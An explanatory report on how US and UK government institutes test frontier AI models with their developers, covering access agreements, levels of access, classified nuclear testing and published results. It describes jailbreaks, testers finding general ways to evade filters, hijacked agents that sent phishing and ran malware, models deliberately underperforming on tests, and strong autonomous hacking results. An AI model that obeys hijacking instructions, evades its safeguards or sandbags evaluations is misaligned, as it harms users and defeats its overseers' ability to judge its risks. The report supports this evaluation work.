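# Government testing of frontier AI models with their developers, and whether deregulation weakens national security capacity

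## How governments came to test frontier AI models

Since 2023 the American and British governments have tested some of the most capable AI models to find out whether they could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Some of this testing happens before a model's public release, and most of it is done under voluntary agreements with the companies that build the models. Britain tests models through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States does much of its testing through a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. The centre has had three names in three years, and this report uses the second, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

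### Models, evaluations and uplift

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The models that fit this description change every few months, so officials who wanted to attach promises or duties to the term have had to define it more precisely. In July 2023 the White House used it to mean "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a phrase that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, highlighted at the time (CNAS, 2023). Read literally, this covered only models that no company had yet released. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mainly used the amount of computing consumed in training. President Trump's order of June 2026 uses a classified threshold of cyber capability and calls a model above it a "covered frontier model". A company can count its own computing and report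 the figure in advance, though the figure is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Determining whether a model passes a capability threshold requires testing it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Many evaluations, usually called benchmarks, are like exams, with a fixed set of questions and a marking scheme. In others, known as red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get the model to produce harmful output or misbehave in ways its developer did not foresee.

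FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent example. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, with the best reaching roughly 67%. On safeguards, models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases, and their willingness to answer did not correspond to the balance of risk and benefit.

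Security officials most want to know a model's uplift, meaning how much it adds to what a person could do without it, and a score of this kind does not settle that. Uplift depends on the user as well as the model. A model that reproduces a textbook procedure gives little uplift to a chemist who owns the textbook, but it may give a good deal to a novice who would not have known which book to open. Methods for measuring uplift are still unsettled. The US government released a first public draft of guidance on the subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November 2026 ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Comments are open until 22 February.

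### Why governments run their own tests

Governments treat only some of the harms AI models can do as matters of national security. The 2023 US executive order (Federal Register, 2023) made an early attempt to define which ones. It singled out models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also named models that could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets, and models that could evade human control through deception. Few people know how to make a pathogen or a nerve agent, which has itself been a protection, and the worry is that models could supply that knowledge. The concern with cyberattacks is more about scale, since the same flawed software may run in a great many hospitals, banks and utilities.

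Companies test their own models for these dangers, but the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute, gave two reasons for governments to test them too. First, it argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, grading a model's answer about a nuclear device requires knowing the right answer, which states do not share. Second, most evaluations of the most advanced models then took place inside the companies, and neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results.

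The secrecy argument is strongest for nuclear weapons and weaker for cyber, where private firms hold much of the expertise. The American division of labour partly reflects this. The 2023 order required the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to build tools to test models for nuclear, biological and chemical threats. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations. Its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risk, but not nuclear weapons.

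A more practical reason is that governments need questions no developer has seen if they want results they can trust. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Once the questions circulate, a model can learn them in training and score well without the underlying ability. Fenkell's company builds private tests and has an interest in making this argument, but the problem affects any exam whose questions are public.

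The British institute's founding paper conceded that tests might not reveal the limits of a model's capabilities or show that safeguards work. The institute hoped the tests would provide an early warning, but it ruled out declaring any system "safe".

### Testing capacity, and what can damage it

Testing capacity is what a government needs to test models and act on the results. It includes staff who understand machine learning and others who understand weapons or hacking, some of them with security clearances. They need money and tools such as private question sets and secure computers. They also need access to the models, and working relationships with the developers who grant it and the agencies that use the findings. A shortage of any one of these can leave the others unused. For example, an office with excellent chemists can test only what is already on sale if it has no access to unreleased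 models, and one with early access but too few people has to choose which models to skip. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, reported a warning from Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that testing will exhaust the limited talent available if the definition of a covered frontier model is too broad.

Deregulation means removing, or declining to adopt, legal duties on AI developers. A budget cut changes what the government's own testers can do. A government can do either without the other, and could even repeal every rule while doubling the testers' budget. Reorganisation moves tasks between agencies or replaces the people in charge. In July 2026, for instance, Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director three months after taking over, as Axios' *Scoop* reported. The Commerce Department said that the appointment had always been temporary. The resignation may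 have affected the centre's work, but it did not change developers' legal obligations.

Secrecy can be mistaken for a decline in testing. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, reports that CAISI's early access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. When a testing office publishes less, outsiders often cannot tell whether it is testing less or testing more and telling only officials.

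These changes are distinct, even if a new administration makes them all within a few months, but they may be linked. A legal duty can give a testing office a reason to exist, or some leverage over a reluctant company, so the office could lose staff or access if the duty is repealed. Anyone who blames deregulation for a loss of capacity has to show how the repeal led to the loss of staff, funding or access to models.

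### From the 2023 commitments to the present

In the United States, moves toward government testing began on 21 July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised to test their systems for security risks before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information on managing those risks with governments and others. The White House fact sheet announcing the commitments, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), contained no promise to let government officials test a model.

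President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 added a legal duty to report, based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", which is roughly a large general-purpose model capable of posing a serious risk to security. The company had to keep the government informed about its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and how it protected the training and the weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance that NIST would write. Until that guidance existed, it had to report any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software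 to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The duty provisionally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well.

This was a duty to report, and companies did not have to pass a test, hand over their models or wait for permission before release. Later accounts sometimes blur this point. PPC Land, for example, describes the order as having required developers to conduct safety tests, though the text required them to report results. The order also directed government agencies to build their own capacity, separately from any regulation of companies. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming, and the Department of Energy had the same time to plan its evaluation tools. The Department of Homeland Security had 180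 days to assess how AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

On 1 November 2023, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would sit within NIST and develop standards for testing models. The date comes from a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Britain launched its own AI Safety Institute a day later. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, this made the existing Frontier AI Taskforce permanent.

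Donald Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration called its requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". The revocation went beyond deregulation, because it ended the order's instructions to agencies as well as the reporting duty. It did not abolish the US institute, and it did not remove a legal right to test models before release, because the order had never given the government one.

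The British and American institutes both changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that its work "won't change". The same announcement said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although its founding paper had listed bias among the subjects for early evaluations. On 3 June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a revised remit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

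Government interest in testing rose sharply again in April 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, a model that could uncover thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Because of this ability, the company gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. PPC Land reported alarm among governments, banks and technology firms. The Trump administration had begun by repealing a reporting requirement for developers, but in May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government assess their models before public release. The June executive order then invited developers to submit the models with the strongest cyber capabilities for review.

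On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By late October the American centre, CAISI, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of the order. Some federal agencies still write "AI", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and the centre's own web page still carries an assessment of a Chinese model under the name CAISI.

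Neither institute has ever had the power to block a release. According to its founding paper, the British institute "is not a regulator" and holds no responsibility for release decisions. NIST lists the tasks of the American centre, CAISI, as voluntary agreements, evaluations, guidelines and coordination with other agencies, with nothing about approving models. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying of AI models in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it". A Congressional Research Service briefing notes that the June 2026 order does not impose licensing, but it also records that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Other parts of the US government may therefore still restrict a model that CAISI cannot block.

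## How a developer gives a government access to a model

CAISI and UK AISI have no power to demand an unreleased model, so testing one before release requires the developer's consent. The developer and the testers sign an agreement, choose which version of the model to test, and set up a secure connection to it. The testers then have a few days or weeks to run their evaluations and report to the developer. If they find a weakness, the developer can fix it and ask them to test again. This sometimes continues long after the model's public release.

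### The agreements and their legal force

On 29 August 2024, the institute that later became CAISI announced the first American agreements, which were separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. (Some later accounts put them in 2025, perhaps because NIST updated its web page in February 2025.) According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set out how the institute would receive "major new models" before and after public release. The parties also agreed to research ways of evaluating models and reducing their risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

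On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before release, assess them afterwards, and test them in classified environments. Any resulting product improvements are voluntary. NIST added that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models. It did not say how many of these evaluations took place before release, or how many models they covered.

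CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The government announced the agreements without publishing their texts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has to offer every major model, how early, or in which version. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

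Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces agreements with the US and UK governments. The company will work with CAISI to test Microsoft's frontier models and develop shared datasets and procedures for probing how AI systems fail. It will work with UK AISI to study high-risk capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive contexts. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists the same three topics. Much of this work is joint research into how to test, so the number of signed agreements is a poor guide to how many unreleased models a government sees.

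A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding. If a company delivers a model late, sends a weaker version or skips one, the institute cannot enforce the memorandum in court. The company also does not have to act on what the testers find, and the government is free to stop testing.

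A cooperative research and development agreement is firmer. American federal laboratories have been able to sign these contracts with companies since the 1980s. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, and it can withhold commercially sensitive results from public records requests for up to five years. NIST used this type of agreement for the AI Safety Institute's large consortium of companies and universities. The agreement can commit a company to particular contributions and settle who owns the results. But the company still chooses whether to sign and can usually leave after giving notice, so the agreement does not guarantee access to a future model if the developer objects. Even without either document, federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets they learn in their work without authorisation.

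### Choosing a version and connecting to it

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) is the fullest public description of how a government prepares a test. The institute looked for models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. It conceded that this could miss other systems that pose risks.

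Choosing which version of a model to test is hard because developers keep changing it until release. Testers who start early may examine a model that differs from the one the public gets, but if they wait for the final version, they may have almost no time to test it. The AI Security Institute was considering doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model similar enough to the final one, though it said that what counts as similar enough was an open question.

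To save time, the institute's staff write the experiments, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, and have reviewers approve them, before the model arrives. The institute calls this preregistration. As with preregistered medical trials, it also makes it harder to change the measure of success after seeing the results.

Testers usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their prompts to the company's computers and returns the answers, so the model's weights never leave the company. The AI Security Institute gives a separate code name to each main AI company and each pre-release exercise, and limits information to listed staff. It also runs regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into its systems. To keep its questions private from developers, the institute wants guarantees that they will not log its tests, and it prefers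 to share only enough about its methods for a company to trust the results.

### The test period

The British institute sorts its testing into three tiers, which it described in 2024 as an ideal it was still working towards. The first consists of automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, testers spend one to two weeks on a second tier, working on the model by hand and developing new ways around its safeguards. The third tier can take several weeks and includes full red-teaming by experts. It sometimes also includes an uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

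In some automated tests, the model answers open-ended questions, and a second AI model grades the answers using marking guides written by experts. The testers check the grader's scores against human graders' scores. In other tests, the model gets software tools and must complete a task alone, such as finding a piece of text hidden on a target computer. Experts also work through scenarios with the model, step by step, to see where it helps.

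Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Testers reword prompts, supply tools, adjust settings and let the model try repeatedly. A tester who does this badly will report that a model lacks an ability that a determined attacker could bring out. Testers can also overstate a model's ability by tuning prompts on the same tasks they use to score it, so the AI Security Institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

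Testers often lack the time to do all of this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares actual practice with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and UK AISI and others had about as long for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, according to the paper, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. By UK AISI's own estimates, a week is enough for the first tier and perhaps a hurried second one. Longer access takes up more of the company's staff time and may delay the release.

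### Reporting, fixing and retesting

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of what happens after government testers find something. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a collaboration with UK AISI on safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change some products, correct how it enforced its policies, and retrain some of its classifiers (separate AI systems that detect dangerous content). OpenAI also built special test versions in response to UK AISI's findings.

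Retesting matters because a fix for one attack may leave many similar attacks open. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers found a general method of evading the company's filters. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack rather than block only the example. The company kept daily communication channels open with the testers during critical phases.

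Some government testing happens after a model's release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf, and used that access to learn how the system was built. It then tested the released version and found two security flaws. CAISI at first thought attackers could not exploit them, but later found a way to do so by combining them with another kind of attack. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

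A model can also become more capable after release without any change to its weights. The AI Security Institute lists events that might justify a new test, such as a company connecting the model to web search or letting it handle longer inputs. Outside developers can also release software that helps the model work through long tasks.

Both companies chose which findings to publish, and had reason to choose weaknesses they had fixed. The two governments have supported the companies' accounts in general terms. NIST credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements", and the British AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. This is good evidence that a cycle of reporting, fixing and retesting exists, but much weaker evidence about how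 often a company leaves a reported weakness unfixed.

### What testers can conclude at each level of access

Researchers usually divide access into three levels. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view. Dividing access into five levels makes it easier to see how much each addition helps. As an invented example, suppose a tester has 100 questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, most of which a trained biologist could answer but a novice could not.

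At the lowest level of access, the tester uses the public interface like any other customer, after the company has released the model. The model refuses 92 of the 100 questions and answers eight, five of them correctly. The score of 5 out of 100 shows that someone who simply asks will get little help, but the tester learns almost nothing about how well the model could answer if it didn't refuse. Eight answers are too few to estimate this, since five correct out of eight is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Charnock and colleagues also note that safeguards can hide a model's real abilities under public access, and that limits on the number of requests can leave evaluators with too few answers for reliable statistics.

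At the second level the company supplies a version with its safeguards reduced. This is often a "helpful-only" model, which has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse them, and the company may also switch off its filters. In the example the tester asks the same 100 questions and gets 71 correct answers. This shows that the model is capable and looked safe earlier because its safeguards were effective. The tester can also work out how much depends on those safeguards. If a red-teamer finds a way to get the guarded version to answer 80 questions, and it is right as often as the helpful-only model, an attacker using the same method would get about 57 correct answers. The released model could therefore give an attacker between 5 and 71 correct answers, depending on the attacker's skill.

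A better prompt might raise the score above 71. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) describes the worst behaviour that testers find by trying inputs as a "lower bound" on the worst the model could do. The score also does not measure uplift, which depends on the user as well as the model.

The third level adds the model's visible reasoning and the company's internal documents. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and companies often hide the full text from customers. If the reasoning behind some of the 29 wrong answers contains the right diagnosis, followed by a vague reply, the tester learns that the model could make the diagnosis but withheld it. If the reasoning is only confused, the model probably could not make the diagnosis. This evidence is imperfect because the written steps do not always reflect how the model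 reached its answer.

Documents help testers decide where to look. A company might disclose which dangerous subjects the training data covered, how its filters work or what its own tests found. Companies vary widely in how much they disclose. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluation group, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is better than nothing, but it does not show whether OpenAI's own tests were any good, as full reports and transcripts would. Anthropic disclosed more to CAISI and UK AISI, giving them details of its safeguards' design, known weaknesses and the live scores that its classifiers assigned to each exchange. With the scores, a tester can tell an attempt that nearly succeeded from one that had no chance.

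Deeper access makes some findings harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out that it had switched off its account-banning system during UK AISI's tests, and that the testers could read the reasoning of its monitoring models. Real attackers have neither advantage, so some of the failures would be much harder for them to find. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the point is sound. Testing with inside help can show that a weakness exists, but not how likely an outsider is to find it.

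Fine-tuning is the fourth level. The tester trains the model a little further on chosen examples, which can stop it from refusing requests or bring out abilities that prompting missed. If this raises the score in the example from 71 to 84, the tester has learned what a customer might achieve if the company sells fine-tuning, or a thief with stolen weights. However, the extra training may have taught the model some of the answers. Using different questions for training and testing reduces this problem but does not remove it, because related questions draw on the same background knowledge.

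Charnock and colleagues class both fine-tuning and seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers as grey-box access. Seeing the probabilities helps most with rare events. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of giving a dangerous answer to a question. A tester who asks ten times will miss that answer about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74), while an attacker who asks a hundred times has a 95% chance of getting it at least once. If the answer is short, a tester with access to the probabilities can read the 3% directly.

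At the fifth level, testers have the weights themselves or an equivalent. They can watch the model's internal activity while it works, alter it, and look for signs that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test. This gives the best chance of finding a hidden ability, but it cannot prove that none exists, because every method searches only some of the possibilities. It also does not show how the finished product behaves with its filters on, and it carries the greatest risk that the weights will be stolen. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes an intermediate option, "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Charnock and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model. A government needs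 no permission to start at this level if anyone can download the model's weights. CAISI has evaluated such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Governments seem to have reached the third level with the most cooperative companies. In 2024 the AI Security Institute said that good evaluations required a helpful-only model, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning. The 2025 accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI list the first two but don't mention fine-tuning or weights. Companies have some reason for caution, because testers with grey-box access can infer details of a model's design, and an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues argue that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and tightly controlled APIs would address most of these risks, and that fine-tuning access is "clearly within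 reach" for frontier companies now. Their argument is more persuasive for a government laboratory with cleared staff and its own security specialists than for a small outside evaluator. They concede that they relied on public information, so governments may have had deeper access in private.

### Classified testing and the TRAINS taskforce

Classified testing is used for subjects in which the right answers are secret. People with security clearances run the model on computers approved for secret material, so they can use prompts and marking guides that contain real secrets. But the company may not be allowed to see the prompt that produced a bad answer, or learn exactly why the answer was bad, which makes the fault harder to fix.

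The AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024 to bring together people with relevant knowledge from across the US government. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop new evaluations together, share equipment and expertise, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

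CAISI chairs the taskforce, and experts from the other agencies can join its evaluations and comment on them. A company therefore deals with one office instead of negotiating separately with the weapons laboratories, the cyber agencies and the health researchers. This makes CAISI's position within the government important to all of them. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally.

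### Testing for nuclear risks

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its specialists tested whether people could use the model to find dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

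Neither side could have done the work alone, since Anthropic had the model and the NNSA had the secret knowledge. After about a year of testing, they decided to build a classifier to detect worrying nuclear conversations between users and Claude. This was harder to divide between them, because the NNSA could not share its secrets to train the classifier and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations to check it.

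According to Anthropic's 2025 account, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a low enough level of classification to share with the company, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. To test it without using real conversations, Anthropic generated artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop) from examples supplied by the NNSA. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and the two sides repeated the process to improve the classifier.

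The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These results are good, but the test was small. The figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, which would leave about 80 or 90 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless nuclear conversations would still have about a 9% chance of making no errors on 80 of them. Many more people ask chatbots about nuclear power, medicine or the news than about building a bomb, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

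When Anthropic applied the classifier to a share of real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic said it would share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

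The same division of labour worked in a cyber project, where Anthropic supplied its model and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory contributed expertise and physical equipment for a more realistic test. But such partnerships also depend on the government's wider relations with the company. After President Trump ordered a review in early 2026, during a dispute over military use of Claude, an NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

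## What government tests have found

Most of the results CAISI and UK AISI have published concern how well models can hack and how far Chinese models trail American ones. They have published much less on biological and chemical weapons, where a detailed result could help an attacker.

### DeepSeek and the gap with American models

CAISI's most detailed public reports are on Chinese models with downloadable weights, which it can test without the developer's help. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, including some public ones and others it had built privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

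The differences in security were larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's training to refuse harmful requests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user with tools such as email. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

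A policymaker could reasonably cite the hijacking result to justify keeping DeepSeek agents away from government email. The jailbreak result is weaker evidence of weapons risk, because CAISI counted how often the model complied, and a compliant answer may still be wrong or useless. Anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing, so a model that scored better would still have offered limited protection.

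The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". His department promotes American industry, which is a reason to read its comparisons with care. However, CAISI has also published results that don't suit this message. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

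CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also included two tests whose questions are not public. In one of them, PortBench, the model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

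CAISI combined the scores by adapting item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI rescaled ability so that each extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 13, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

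Some of the underlying scores were much closer than this:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held out) | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
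| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public software test and by 34 on the held-out one. The simpler explanation is that the public test has become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. DeepSeek may instead have trained its model to do well on public tests, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost the same drop. Either way, an official who saw only the public scores would have thought the two countries' models nearly level.

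In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for political bias as well as hacking ability. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but it solved only 40% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. It agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, later complained that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings (committee Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm*, 2026).

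### Simulated attacks by Mythos and Kimi K3

UK AISI's best-known result concerns Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete challenges at this level before April 2025.

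These challenges test single skills, but a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. It estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

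Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is a steadier measure because it also uses the failed attempts. UK AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

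UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone had given it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is not evidence that the model could break into a well-guarded bank. The model also failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial plant, although it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before it reached the machinery. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported a month later that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

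Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but caused no catastrophe when it was released. UK AISI's tests support the comparison between the models, since GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks. But the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the ability is harmless, because OpenAI released the model with safeguards and criminals take time to adopt new tools. If two companies have reached the same ability within weeks, a government can't contain it through an agreement with one of them.

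Repeated testing also lets governments estimate how quickly models' capabilities are growing. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. AISI shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend.

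In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Moonshot model. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. One test, the public benchmark ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards turning known software flaws into working attacks. It uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target on about 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 never did.

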